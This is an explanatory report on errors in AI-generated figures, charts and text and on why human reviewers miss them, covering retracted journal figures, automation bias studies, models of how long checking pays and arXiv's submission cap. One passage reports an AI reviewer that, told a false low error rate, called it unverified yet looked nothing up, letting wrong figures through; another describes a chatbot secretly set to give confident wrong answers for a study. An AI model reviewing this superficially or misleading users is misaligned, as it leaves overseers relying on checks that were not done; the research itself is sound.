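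Many of those errors must have come from the prompts, because the same generator reached 93.5 per cent with better ones. A language model wrote these prompts after listing the relations in the paper, following instructions that the researchers had refined with human feedback. But even a good prompt doesn't prevent every error. In a separate study of 1,964 figures, Yuan and colleagues describe two pictures generated from the same prompt, one of which left out a step that the prompt required. Omissions made up 63 per cent of the failures in that study, and they are especially hard to notice because nothing in the picture looks wrong.

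A diagram's visual appeal is not evidence of its accuracy. In *AIBench*, Liao, Jiang and colleagues (2026) had people rank figures for 300 papers by appearance. GPT-Image-1.5's figures ranked first and Nano Banana Pro's second, ahead of the papers' own. In *SciDiagBench*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) had AI systems redraw published diagrams and scored the results against the originals, with 0.5 meaning equal quality. The simplest system, which used Nano Banana Pro, scored 0.51 for layout and 0.48 for logical accuracy. Two systems with more elaborate designs also scored higher for layout than for logical accuracy, though the gaps were mostly small.

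Together, the tests suggest that misspelt labels are becoming rare in the best generators' output, but that wrong proportions and connections, which are harder to see, are still fairly common.

### Nonsense labels in two journals

Figures with obvious errors can pass peer review. In February 2024, *Frontiers in Cell and Developmental Biology* published an article on sperm stem cells with a picture of a rat whose penis was taller than its body. The labels included "testtomcels" and "Dissisilcied". According to Popular Science's *A ridiculous AI-generated rat penis made it into a peer-reviewed journal*, three other figures, which showed cell signalling pathways, had similar gibberish around them but looked less absurd at first. The journal retracted the article within days.

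The authors had credited Midjourney, an image generator, as the journal's rules required. The rules also required AI-generated figures to be checked for accuracy, and the people involved disagreed about who had failed to ensure this. Frontiers said a reviewer had asked for revisions to the figures and the authors had not responded. One reviewer reportedly told Motherboard, a technology news site, that they had assessed only the science and that it was up to Frontiers to decide about the figure. Both accounts could be true, but Frontiers published the article without an answer to the reviewer's request.

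The second article appeared on 19 November 2025 in *Scientific Reports*, a Springer Nature journal, and proposed an AI system to help diagnose autism. Its first figure showed a parent fused to a slab of concrete, a bicycle with an impossible seat, and the words "Factor Fexcectorn". The label "AUTISM" seemed to point to a small ball outside someone's brain. Rafal Marszalek, the editor-in-chief, told No Breakthroughs for its article *Riding the Autism Bicycle to Retraction Town* that two independent reviewers had supported publication after two rounds of review. He attributed the outcome to human error and said the journal was already retracting the article.

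Readers of the article itself learned less. As Emory University's *Medical Frymbial* points out, the journal took nine days to add an editor's note. In it, the journal said only that editors were considering criticisms, although Springer Nature had apparently already told No Breakthroughs that the article would be retracted. The retraction followed in December, according to the website Research Square's withdrawal notice for its preprint of the article, *Bridging the Gap*.

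The ridiculous figure also drew attention to errors in the text that might otherwise have gone unnoticed for much longer. Nick Erickson, who is listed on the public page of the AI model that the article used, glanced at the text and found that it misstated what the model's name stands for. The article also recommended the model for large datasets, although the model works only on small ones. Online commenters suspected that some references were fabricated, but No Breakthroughs looked them up and they appeared to be real.

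### The GPT-5 launch charts

People also produce charts that contradict their own labels. In August 2025, OpenAI presented its GPT-5 model in a livestream with bar charts comparing it with earlier models. FlowingData, a website about data graphics, noticed that the bar for 69.1 per cent was the same height as the bar for 30.8 per cent, when it should have been 2.2 times as tall. The bar for 52.8 per cent was taller than either. On another chart, about deception by AI models, the bar for 50.0 was shorter than the bar for 47.4.

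Many people suspected that AI had made the charts, since an AI company was using them to promote an AI model. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, blamed human error. Tech.co's *OpenAI Apologizes for ‘Mega Chart Screwup’ from GPT-5 Launch* quotes him as saying that "people were working late and were very tired". One slide had the right numbers but the wrong bars, and another had wrong numbers. OpenAI corrected the charts in its written announcement.

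Nobody outside OpenAI can confirm its explanation of human error, and the company had an obvious reason to prefer one that did not involve its product. The explanation is plausible, because anyone who types labels over bars by hand can mismatch them. But an employee could equally have pasted in a generated chart without checking it, which would also be human error. A bar of the wrong height is therefore poor evidence of where a chart came from.

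### Figures drawn from code

A language model can also write instructions that ordinary software uses to draw the figure. Graphviz, a free program for drawing diagrams, accepts lines such as "release -> master", positions the boxes and draws the arrows between them. Every arrow then leaves one box and enters another, and the labels appear exactly as written in the file. For charts, the model can write code for a plotting program, which calculates the height of each bar from the data.

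*PaperBanana* (Zhu, Meng and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that illustrates scientific papers. The system uses an image generator for diagrams of methods, because code can struggle with specialised icons and unusual shapes, but writes plotting code for statistical charts "for numerical precision". Wang and colleagues left charts and tables out of their benchmark because they consider conventional software better suited to making them.

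A figure drawn by code matches its instructions, but the instructions can be wrong. If a model writes "feature -> master", Graphviz draws the arrow even though it is forbidden. Plotting code would have prevented the mismatched bars at the GPT-5 launch if the labels came from the same data, but it would not have corrected the wrong numbers on the other slide. A model can also leave out a data point or start an axis at 50, which makes a small difference look large.

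Zhang and colleagues also tested diagrams made with code, which GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, wrote as Graphviz instructions. On a scale from 0 to 1, these diagrams scored 0.09 for matching the structure of the papers' own figures, and those by Nano Banana Pro scored 0.12. Both scores are so low that much of the shortfall probably comes from the test, since an accurate diagram may match poorly if it divides the method into different boxes from the original. Still, the result gives no reason to think that a model is better at working out what the arrows should be when it writes code.

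Code can also introduce layout errors, especially if the model has to choose the position of everything itself, as it does in SVG, a format that describes a picture as shapes and text at given coordinates. Wang and colleagues tested AutoFigure, a system that plans its diagrams in SVG, and found that 98 of its 110 diagrams had severe defects, such as overlapping text or missing characters. They suggest that the format may be part of the reason. Unlike a reversed arrow, these faults can be seen by looking at the figure.

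The code for a diagram or chart already lists the arrows or numbers that reviewers would otherwise have to extract from the picture. They can compare it with the source line by line and correct an arrow by changing one line, whereas changing part of a generated picture can damage the rest. *SciDiagramEdit* (2026) tests how well AI systems revise scientific diagrams. GPT-Image-2 produced polished edits but tended to alter the original labels, superscripts and numbers. A system that edited the SVG file preserved the text and symbols, but its diagrams looked noticeably worse.

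## Why people checking AI drafts miss errors

Many doctors in the United States now receive AI-written draft replies to patients' online messages and should correct the drafts before sending them. In 2025, Biro and colleagues gave 20 primary care physicians 18 patient messages with draft replies, and four of the drafts contained errors. According to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, the doctors missed the errors in two thirds of the faulty drafts on average, and only one doctor addressed all four. Ninety per cent of the doctors agreed that the drafts were trustworthy.

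These doctors were reading short texts about their own subject and could change anything, so a lack of expertise or authority probably does not explain the result. They had probably also heard of AI errors. Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,503 people in the United States for *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* and found that awareness of such mistakes was high. Many respondents said they check AI output, for example by comparing it with other online sources, but people can believe they have checked something well when they have not.

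### Errors that look like everything else

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people who knew Python complete six programming tasks with an AI agent that wrote the code. In two tasks, the code was correct. In two others, it failed an automatic check, and a comment pointed out the problem. In the remaining two, it passed the check but broke a written requirement, which participants could discover only by reading the code closely or testing it on well-chosen examples. The researchers had warned everyone that the check covered only basic functionality.

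Participants readily found the faults that the check had exposed, but they missed 43 of the 71 silent faults, which it had not exposed. In 34 of those 43 cases they rated their confidence in the finished program at 4 or 5 out of 5, and their average confidence was only slightly lower than when they had fixed the fault. Beginners fixed 17 per cent of the silent faults and advanced programmers 57 per cent, but experience with AI agents made no difference. Participants spent nearly twice as long on the tasks where they fixed the fault (10.8 minutes against 5.8), although some of that time must have gone on the repair itself.

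Prose usually has no automatic check, so a reader in a hurry judges it by how it sounds. That works fairly well with human drafts, because someone who has half understood a source often writes a vague or clumsy sentence about it, and experienced editors learn to check those sentences. But a language model can write as smoothly about an invented finding as about a real one. In *Can Humans Tell?*, a 2026 experiment with news texts, readers could not distinguish the machine-written items from the human ones.

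In *How do Humans Process AI-generated Hallucination Contents* (2026), researchers used scalp electrodes to record the brain activity of 27 people reading AI-generated text. Readers' brain responses to false and true words differed only when they correctly recognised the false content. The researchers suggest that fluent, plausible wording dampens the reaction that would normally signal a conflict. A simpler explanation is that some readers did not know the relevant facts, so the false content did not conflict with anything they knew.

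Better presentation doesn't necessarily make checking more accurate. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, designed a display that showed a task's requirements and the assumptions an AI agent had made. People using it found errors faster and felt more confident, but were no more accurate.

### Deferring to the machine

Automation bias, or undue deference to a machine, has been a concern in aviation for decades, but some of the clearest measurements of it come from medicine. Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms, each shown with a suggested grade. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists graded 82 per cent of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and 46 per cent when it was wrong. Among inexperienced radiologists,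 the share fell from 80 to 20 per cent.

The radiologists only believed that the suggestions came from an AI product, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning. The review also calls it plausible that fluent AI text strengthens the bias, but the studies it covers did not test this. A warning may not remove the bias. In a chest X-ray test described in *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, clinicians followed wrong AI advice even after the researchers had told them the system was unreliable.

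In *Thinking — Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) studied deference to chatbots in three experiments with 1,372 participants and 9,593 trials. They adapted the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of puzzles whose obvious answers are wrong. In the best-known puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but many people first think it costs 10.

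Shaw and Nave let some participants consult a chatbot while solving puzzles. They had secretly instructed it to answer some puzzles correctly and to give confident wrong answers to others. Participants consulted it on more than half of the puzzles. In the first experiment, those who consulted it followed its correct answers more than 90 per cent of the time and its wrong answers about 80 per cent of the time, according to Dolan (2026) in *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to “cognitive surrender,” study finds*.

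The 80 per cent figure probably exaggerates the chatbot's influence. People working alone solved only about 46 per cent of the puzzles, so some of those who accepted a wrong answer would have been wrong anyway. Comparing the groups' overall accuracy is safer, because Shaw and Nave assigned people to them at random. Participants with access to the chatbot solved 71 per cent of the puzzles when it was right and 31 per cent when it was wrong. Wrong advice therefore lowered accuracy by about 15 percentage points, even though people did not always ask for it. Access to the chatbot also made participants more confident, whether or not it was right.

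In the third experiment, half the participants could earn 20-cent bonuses for correct answers and learned immediately whether each answer was right. They rejected 42 per cent of the chatbot's wrong answers, while the other participants rejected 20 per cent. Because Shaw and Nave introduced the payment and the feedback together, their separate effects are unknown. Feedback may also have helped the programmers. After Dissanayake and colleagues showed them the results of their first three tasks, the programmers fixed 51 per cent of silent faults, up from 28 per cent, though practice could explain part of the gain. Editors seldom get such prompt feedback and may learn of a published error months later or not at all.

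Shaw and Nave's 80 per cent figure is not an estimate of how many errors editors miss, because their participants were solving reasoning puzzles. Each puzzle contained everything needed to solve it, whereas someone checking a quotation has to find the source. Participants could also ignore the chatbot, while an editor starts with the AI's draft.

Wharton Executive Education's *Thinking Fast, Slow, Artificially* (2026) points out that deferring to a machine can be rational if it is more accurate than the person. But organisations pay for review because some drafts are wrong, and a reviewer who defers to a wrong draft leaves its errors in place.

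### Rare errors

People are worse at finding things that rarely appear. In 2005 the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had people search cluttered pictures for tools, much as airport staff search luggage for weapons. People missed 7 per cent of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, and 30 per cent when only one picture in 100 did.

One likely reason is that people give up sooner when they keep finding nothing. Another is that rare errors make a reviewer's doubts less reliable. Suppose a reviewer doubts 75 per cent of the false statements in a text and 5 per cent of the true ones:

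share of doubts that are justified = false statements doubted ÷ all statements doubted

Suppose a reviewer doubts 75 per cent of false statements and 5 per cent of true ones. If 200 of 1,000 statements are false, the reviewer doubts 150 false statements and 40 true ones, so 79 per cent of the doubts are justified. If only 10 are false, the reviewer doubts 7 or 8 false statements and about 50 true ones, so only 13 per cent of the doubts are justified. Each doubt means checking the source. After enough checks that find no error, many reviewers will start to ignore their doubts.

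As AI models improve, reviewers may catch a smaller share of the errors that remain. Better drafts are still preferable because fewer errors are likely to get through in total. In Wolfe's experiment, people missed about 3.5 tools per 100 pictures when tools were common and 0.3 when they were rare. The risk is that an organisation measures its reviewers' catch rate on drafts full of errors and assumes the same rate applies when errors are rare.

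Wolfe's participants searched pictures, so it is less certain how far the effect applies to reading. Dissanayake and colleagues found a pattern that resembles it. Programmers caught 12 of 24 silent faults when the previous task had failed visibly, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came between the visible failure and the silent fault. Vigilance may fade very quickly after a success, but only six people contributed to the lower figure, so chance may have exaggerated the drop. Overall, programmers caught 39 per cent of the silent faults that came before the visible failure in a set of three tasks and 40 per cent of those that came after it, so on average seeing a visible failure did not help. Faults were also not rare in this experiment, since four of the six tasks contained one.

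### Editing without verifying

A reviewer can work hard on a draft without checking any of its claims. The doctors in Biro's experiment sent 35 to 45 per cent of the faulty drafts unedited, according to a summary by epocrates, a medical reference service. They missed the error in about 67 per cent of the faulty drafts, so in roughly a quarter of cases they must have edited the draft but left the error in.

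An editor can judge rhythm, grammar and clarity without leaving the page, and each change feels like progress. To verify a claim, the editor has to stop reading and consult another source, usually only to find that the claim was correct.

*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) describes careless checking in an experiment where 77 people used a chatbot for tasks such as summarising an article. The researchers had supplied the chatbot with plausible falsehoods. People who relied on it too heavily tended to start without properly understanding the task and to copy whole paragraphs. Some hesitated over a false statement but then accepted it.

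One possible remedy is to tell editors that AI wrote the draft. In *Accepted with Minor Revisions*, Hazra, Majumder and colleagues (2026) tested whether this changes how much they edit. They asked 297 people with a background in computer science to prepare abstracts of scientific papers for an imaginary conference. Some received the published abstract and others received one written by GPT-4o, but the researchers told only half of the editors which they had. Editors could earn a $15 bonus if reviewers accepted their version.

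Labeling abstracts as AI-generated did not make editors change them more. In the study by Hazra and colleagues, editors changed an average of 245 characters in AI abstracts when they did not know the source and 210 when they did, a difference that could be due to chance. (Hazra and colleagues conclude that editors changed AI abstracts more when they knew the source, which contradicts these averages.) For human abstracts, the average fell from 310 to 248 characters when editors knew the source. Without labels, editors changed AI abstracts less than human ones, apparently because the AI abstracts seemed more readable. Editors with doctorates were an exception and changed the AI abstracts more.

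Many of the changes to AI abstracts were stylistic, such as simpler wording and smoother transitions. Hazra and colleagues planted no errors, so their experiment measures how much people edited, not which errors they caught. A label might lead an editor to check more facts but change fewer words, and the experiment would not detect the extra checking.

### A book and a news site

*The Future of Truth*, Steven Rosenbaum's book about how AI affects people's sense of reality, came out in May 2026. Five days later, a New York Times reporter asked him for the source of one quotation, and within two more days the newspaper reported that the book contained quotations invented by AI. One was attributed to the journalist Kara Swisher, who never said it. Two others were attributed to a book by the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett, who said they "don't appear in the book and they are also wrong", according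 to the Miami Herald.

Knibbs (2026), in *We Asked the Future of Truth Author to Explain*, reported that Rosenbaum at first admitted to "a handful" of bad quotations in *The Future of Truth*. By October the number was 26. Rosenbaum (2026), in *I wrote The Future of Truth and then found to my alarm*, says the book went through five editorial rounds and more than 4,000 tracked changes, and that editors and proofreaders challenged citations. They caught some AI errors, mostly obvious ones such as dead links and false identifiers, but missed the bad quotations that "read cleanly".

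Rosenbaum says AI "fixed" some quotations during editing. If so, a quotation could have been accurate when an editor checked it and wrong by the time the book went to the printer. But he is defending his reputation, and his explanation fits some cases better than others. A real quotation should still be recognisable after polishing, but Barrett recognised nothing.

Five rounds of review give five chances to catch an error in a quotation only if someone compares the quotations with their sources in each round. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues, 2026) draws on research on industrial accidents to describe how a plausible error can pass through a series of steps that all work as intended. A copy editor improves the sentences and a proofreader removes the misprints, but both may assume that someone else has checked the quotations.

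CNET, a technology news site, had a similar failure with much older software. From late 2022 it published 77 personal finance articles that an AI tool had drafted, and told readers that its editors had checked them. In January 2023, after another publication pointed out mistakes, CNET's editors reread the articles, this time knowing there were errors to find, and corrected 41 of them. Many of the corrections were minor, but one article had stated that a $10,000 deposit at 3 per cent interest would earn $10,300 in the first year. It would earn $300, and $10,300 would be the new balance. An editor who understood interest could still miss this error, because the number is familiar and the arithmetic behind it is right.

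### Do people catch more errors in human drafts?

People also miss errors in what other people write. *To Err Is Human* (2025) reports 263 confirmed mistakes in 60 randomly chosen published papers on artificial intelligence. AI drafts don't always contain more errors than human ones. *Effectiveness, Safety, and Workflow Burden of Large Language Model–Based Medical Report Generation* describes a large test with chest X-rays in which assessors recorded missed findings in 18.5 per cent of their ratings of AI reports and 17.8 per cent of their ratings of radiologists' reports.

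It is harder to say whether reviewers catch a smaller share of the errors in AI drafts, because figures from separate studies can support either answer. In *Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow*, radiologists caught 80 to 89 per cent of the errors researchers had planted in 200 reports, while Biro's doctors caught only a third. But the planted errors included spelling mistakes and left-right mix-ups, and the radiologists had been asked to find errors, whereas Biro's doctors were answering patients. On the other hand, *For the record*, a review of research on clinical notes, cites a study of notes drafted by speech recognition, also a machine, in which human review cut clinically significant errors from 63.6 to 7.8 per cent. But speech recognition often produces words that make no sense in context, and a doctor may remember what they actually said.

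To test whether people check less carefully when they believe AI wrote a draft, researchers would have to give all reviewers the same text with the same planted errors, tell half that a person wrote it and half that AI did, and count the errors each group caught and the false alarms. To test whether AI's errors are harder to spot than people's, they would need unlabeled real drafts from both on the same subjects. The drafts should contain errors at similar rates, because the rarity of errors also affects how many reviewers catch. Reviewers would also need their usual tools and deadlines. Most experiments on checking AI output use artificial tasks, according to *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026).

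*Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues, 2026) used a similar design, with mammograms instead of text. Either an AI system or one of five radiologists marked suspicious areas in images from 220 women. Four other radiologists then reviewed the marks, which looked the same whether the AI or a radiologist had made them. The researchers chose at random who marked the images first, the AI or a radiologist, and whether the reviewer knew which.

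The odds that the second radiologist would correct a wrong first opinion were about twice as high when that opinion came from the AI. Knowing whether the AI or a radiologist had given the first opinion also raised the share of errors corrected, from 13.6 to 19.1 per cent. Automation bias would predict fewer corrections of the AI's errors than of the radiologists', but the two sets of errors were not the same. Much of the difference came from the AI's false alarms, some of which were easy to recognise. The second radiologists dismissed 63 per cent of the AI's marks on large, harmless calcium deposits, but only 21 per cent of those on harmless lumps.

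The final decisions were nevertheless less accurate when the AI went first (80.8 per cent against 85.0), because the AI had made more errors to begin with. The same could happen to a publisher that switches to AI drafts. Its editors might catch a larger share of the errors than before but still miss more in total.

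## How much checking is worth doing, and what happens when there is too much to check

Reviewers could catch more errors by spending longer on every draft, but they find fewer with each extra minute, and at some point a publisher does better to stop. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) calculates where that point lies using search theory, a branch of mathematics that B. O. Koopman set out for the US Navy in 1946.

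### When checking stops paying

Suppose a draft contains an error, and a reviewer looking for it needs k minutes on average to find it. The chance of finding it within V minutes is

chance of finding the error = 1 − e^(−V/k)

With k = 5, a reviewer finds 63 per cent of errors in five minutes and 86 per cent in ten, so the second five minutes add much less than the first.

An error that the reviewer finds takes R minutes to repair, and an escaped error costs c minutes of somebody's time later. In Lijo's example R is 10 and c is 600, so catching an error before publication saves 590 minutes. If one draft in ten contains an error, the first minute of checking has a 1.8 per cent chance of finding it and saves almost 11 minutes on average. The thirteenth minute saves slightly less than the minute it costs. The general rule, where q is the share of drafts that contain an error and ln is the natural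 logarithm, is

threshold = k ÷ (c − R) = 5 ÷ 590 ≈ 0.85 per cent

best checking time = k × ln(q ÷ threshold) = 5 × ln(10 ÷ 0.85) ≈ 12 minutes

A reviewer who stops at that point still lets 0.85 per cent of drafts through with an error. Checking, repairs and escaped errors together take about 18 minutes per draft, compared with 60 if nobody checks. But if fewer than 0.85 per cent of drafts contain an error in the first place, checking is not worth doing, because even the first minute takes more time than it saves.

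The threshold depends heavily on how much time an escaped error wastes. It rises to 10 per cent if the error wastes only an hour, and falls to 0.08 per cent if it wastes 100 hours. Lijo did not measure this time, c, and most publishers probably do not know it for their own work, so 0.85 per cent is only an illustration.

### Why better AI saves time before it reduces errors

The table applies Lijo's formulas to drafts of different quality, with the same k, R and c.

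| Drafts with an error | Best checking time | Catch rate | Drafts published with an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 17.8 minutes | 97% | 0.85% |
| 10% | 12.3 minutes | 92% | 0.85% |
| 3% | 6.3 minutes | 72% | 0.85% |
| 1% | 0.8 minutes | 15% | 0.85% |
| 0.5% | none | 0% | 0.5% |

The last column hardly changes because the reviewer stops when another minute of checking would no longer be worth spending. That point depends on how many errors remain in the drafts, not on how many there were at the start. If a better language model cuts the share of faulty drafts from 10 to 1 per cent, the reviewer saves about 11.5 minutes per draft, and readers see as many errors as before. Readers see fewer errors only when the share falls below the threshold. The catch rate also drops steeply as drafts improve, even though the reviewer in this calculation stays equally careful.

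Quicker checking does reduce escaped errors, which is the main argument for the automatic tools discussed later. If k falls from 5 to 2.5 minutes, the threshold halves to 0.42 per cent. With one draft in ten faulty, the best checking time drops from 12.3 to 7.9 minutes. With one in a hundred faulty, it rises from 0.8 to 2.1 minutes, because each minute of checking now catches enough errors to justify a longer check.

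These results rest on strong assumptions. In Lijo's model, a draft contains at most one error that matters, reviewers raise no false alarms, every repair works, and the reviewer decides in advance how long to check. Lijo also tried a version in which the reviewer stops at the first error found. In that version, better AI made the published result slightly worse. The share of drafts published with an error rose from 0.60 per cent when 30 per cent of drafts were faulty to 0.84 per cent when only 2 per cent were.

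The search formula also fits documents only roughly. It assumes that any remaining error is equally likely to be found in each minute of checking, but someone comparing 30 references with a database is finished at the end of the list. And a reviewer who polishes sentences without opening a source may never find a false figure, however long they spend.

Real reviewers may not cut back as far as the formula recommends. In Wolfe's search experiment, people missed fewer tools in total when tools were rare. But the errors that remain in better drafts may be harder to find. If k doubled to 10 minutes, so would the threshold, and a reviewer following the formula would let twice as many errors through.

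### Trusting the drafts too much

The rule works only if the reviewer knows how often the drafts are wrong. If a reviewer believes that 1 per cent of drafts contain an error when 10 per cent do, they check each draft for under a minute, and about 8.5 per cent of drafts go out with an error. This saves around 12 minutes of checking per draft, but dealing with the missed errors later brings the total to 33 minutes more than proper checking would take. Overestimating the error rate by the same factor wastes only about 7 minutes, so a reviewer who has to guess should guess high.

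Lijo tested this on an AI reviewer, Claude Sonnet 5.5, because an experimenter can set the error rate of the drafts it reviews and count everything it looks up. The drafts were short briefs giving three figures for each of three companies, taken from the companies' quarterly reports to the US Securities and Exchange Commission. Some drafts contained one planted error, such as two swapped digits or another company's figure. The reviewer could look up one line of a company's accounts at a time, and nine lookups covered the whole brief. Its instructions counted a lookup as 3 minutes and an escaped error as 10 hours. A full check took 27 minutes, so it was worth doing if more than 4.5 per cent of drafts were faulty.

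When Lijo gave the reviewer the true error rate, the reviewer checked more as the rate rose, but in 96 per cent of these reviews it checked either every line or none. At an error rate of 2 per cent it usually checked nothing, and from 10 per cent upwards it always checked every line.

Lijo then told the AI reviewer that 3 per cent of drafts were faulty, when the true figure was 30 per cent. The reviewer looked up nothing in 29 of 40 reviews, and 22.5 per cent of the briefs went out with a wrong figure. When it had been given the true rate, none did. Under the time values in its instructions, trusting the false rate saved 21 minutes of checking per draft but added 135 minutes for escaped errors. Warning the reviewer to treat the stated rate as unverified made little difference. In 26 of 40 reviews, it called the rate unverified but still looked up nothing.

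The reviewer corrected the draft whenever it saw a line that exposed the wrong figure, so errors escaped only when it hadn't looked at such a line. By contrast, some of the doctors and radiologists in the previous section accepted a wrong answer even with the evidence in front of them. But the reviewer was one AI system following costs written into its instructions, and the result may not carry over to people. The experiment also could not test whether escaped errors stay constant as drafts improve, because a full check of nine lines always found the error.

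### How many clean drafts it takes to stop checking

A publisher has to measure its error rate, and showing that errors are rare takes a lot of checking. If 0.85 per cent of drafts were faulty, the chance of finding no errors in 352 drafts would be about 5 per cent. A publisher that audits 352 drafts and finds no errors can therefore be 95 per cent confident that no more than 0.85 per cent of its drafts are faulty. Even at 12 minutes each, the audits would take about 70 hours, and the result would apply only to that kind of draft and presumably only to that version of the AI.

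Even an AI system that is good enough to go unchecked can also easily fail the test. In Lijo's example, a true error rate of 0.5 per cent is low enough, but a system with that rate would produce 352 clean drafts in a row only about 17 per cent of the time. If an error that gets through takes up 100 hours, the publisher needs about 3,600 clean audits.

When the stakes are lower, the number of clean audits needed becomes manageable. Claude Haiku 5.5, the model that wrote Lijo's drafts, made no errors of its own in 140 briefs. About 67 clean audits would have been enough at the 4.5 per cent threshold in the reviewer's instructions, although the 140 briefs covered only 20 sets of filings and so were not fully independent. In a separate comparison, a reviewer who knew nothing about the drafter's record checked every line of 20 drafts and corrected nothing. Drafting with Haiku and reviewing with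 Sonnet cost 2.2 times as much and took 3.2 times as long as having Sonnet write the briefs alone.

### When someone else pays for the errors

In Lijo's formula, c includes everyone's time, but as Lijo points out, the person who loses time to an escaped error is often not the one who let it through. Suppose a publisher loses 60 of the 600 minutes and readers lose the rest. The publisher's threshold is now 5 ÷ (60 − 10), or 10 per cent, so if one draft in ten is faulty, checking no longer saves it time. Publishing everything unchecked saves it about 8 minutes per draft and takes about 49 from other people. This can happen even if nobody at the publisher is careless or mistaken about the error rate. If the publisher had to bear half the loss, its threshold would fall to 1.7 per cent, and it would have good reason to check.

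The same thing can happen inside an organisation. Lijo imagines two analysts with the same AI draft. One checks it against the source documents, corrects two wrong figures and finishes in 34 minutes. The other reads it, is satisfied and finishes in six. A manager who looks only at time spent will prefer the second analyst, and a contractor paid by the piece has a similar reason to hurry.

Lijo applies this reasoning to an experiment in which consultants used GPT-4 on a task the researchers chose because the model handled it badly. Consultants with GPT-4 and an introduction to prompting took 26.2 minutes on average, and 60.0 per cent of them got the right answer. Those without GPT-4 took 37.7 minutes, and 84.5 per cent were right. The time saved was worthwhile only if someone could catch and undo a wrong answer in less than about 47 minutes. Lijo doubts that many clients would accept that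 trade-off. The consultants may have trusted GPT-4 too much or had little to lose from a wrong answer in an experiment, and the published data cannot separate these explanations.

Publishers also get poor feedback, because they learn only about the errors that someone detects. Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, observes that undetected errors harm people such as patients and litigants, who never deal with the institution that let the errors through. Publishers had acted on hardly any of the papers in the Lancet audit, so most of those errors had probably done them very little harm. The next section describes errors that harmed publishers far more.

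### More drafts than reviewers can check

A publisher that wants to check everything may still not have enough reviewers. Naito states the condition for proper review as

number of items × review time per item ≤ reviewer time available

Suppose a team has about 206 hours a month, enough to give 1,000 drafts the 12.3 minutes that Lijo's rule recommends when one in ten is faulty. It publishes eight or nine drafts with errors. If AI doubles the number of drafts and nobody hires more reviewers, each draft gets about 6 minutes and the team publishes about 58 with errors. Twice as many drafts lead to almost seven times as many escaped errors. Checking the first 1,000 thoroughly and the rest not at all would be worse still, with about 108. (These figures leave out the time that repairs take.)

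Naito cites research on how patent examiners' work changes when they have less time. When examiners were promoted, their office allowed them fewer hours for each application. They then searched less and granted more patents, and the patents they granted were less likely to be valid.

Naito's main argument concerns growth. Institutions usually add reviewers by roughly similar numbers each year, whereas the work can grow by a percentage, so that each year's increase is larger than the last. Suppose it grows by 30 per cent a year and a team is already fully occupied. Doubling the team buys

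ln 2 ÷ ln 1.3 ≈ 2.6 years

Doubling the number of checkers again lets them keep up for another 2.6 years, but requires twice as many new people as the previous doubling. Permanently cutting the work by 95 per cent lets them keep up for 11.4 years. Slowing the growth to 15 per cent a year has a larger effect than it may seem, because the first doubling then lasts about five years.

More accurate AI does not necessarily solve the problem. In Naito's example, AI triples the number of applications to an agency while better screening halves the error rate, so harmful approvals rise by half. Naito describes the capacity condition as an uncalibrated hypothesis, and the 30 per cent figure is an example, not a forecast. The argument depends on whether the work keeps growing faster than reviewers' capacity.

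### arXiv's limit of two papers a month

Submissions to arXiv have grown faster than that. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, reports that the preprint server received 9,869 submissions in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. That is growth of about 10 per cent a year over the first eight years and 40 per cent a year over the last two. The September 2026 submissions also generated almost 9,000 support tickets.

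From 1 October 2026, arXiv limited each submitter to two new papers per calendar month, with no more than three active submissions at a time. Boboris explains that before AI, the effort of writing set a practical limit on submissions, and moderators only had to restrain the few people who went far beyond it. Boboris calls the new rule a stopgap while arXiv improves its tools and procedures.

Part of the reason is that submitters can create work and delays for other people. arXiv's moderators are volunteers. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs its editorial advisory council, said that a fairly small proportion of authors were sending in many low-quality papers and taking up a disproportionate amount of moderators' time (Gault, 2026). Other authors' papers could wait days or weeks as a result. An author with a language model can produce another paper quickly, and until October that author lost nothing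 by giving moderators the extra work.

The cap followed several narrower measures. In late 2025 arXiv largely stopped taking review articles and position papers in computer science. In January 2026 it began requiring new authors to get an endorsement from an established one, and in May it announced one-year bans for people who submit AI slop.

Submissions still reached a record 42,152 in October, the cap's first month, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). The total might have been higher without the cap, but one month is too short to tell. The cap affects only people who would have submitted more than two papers in a month. It also applies only to the submitter, not to every author, and the blogger telescoper (2026) expects large collaborations to get round it by having different co-authors submit. The cap could still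 help moderators if it mainly stops the authors Dietterich described.

Authors may also put more into each paper. Gault reports that arXiv had complained about authors splitting one study into several papers and about dense papers written by AI. A monthly cap discourages splitting, but a combined paper takes longer to moderate. Naito expects authors to put more into each submission wherever an institution limits only the number, and therefore proposes scoring submissions by features that software can count, such as pages and references. Authors whose submissions scored highest would have to wait for hours at an office that checks their identity. Naito presents the waiting only as proof that such a scheme could work, and does not recommend it as it stands. In Naito's simulations, which use assumed growth rates, a limit on submissions never did worse than hiring alone, as long as running it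 took no resources away from review.

Avasthi (2026) objects that arXiv is limiting the scientific record to what its volunteers have time to moderate. Researchers who work with AI can get from a question to a result in days, and even their rejected submissions count towards the limit. This is a real drawback, especially for a careful author with three good papers in a month. But before the limit, moderators' time also restricted how much arXiv could handle, and the resulting delays affected everyone. The objection is strongest if moderation does little to improve what arXiv publishes. The fabricated references that got past moderators give it some support, although moderators were not looking for them.

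### Publishers that control their own volume

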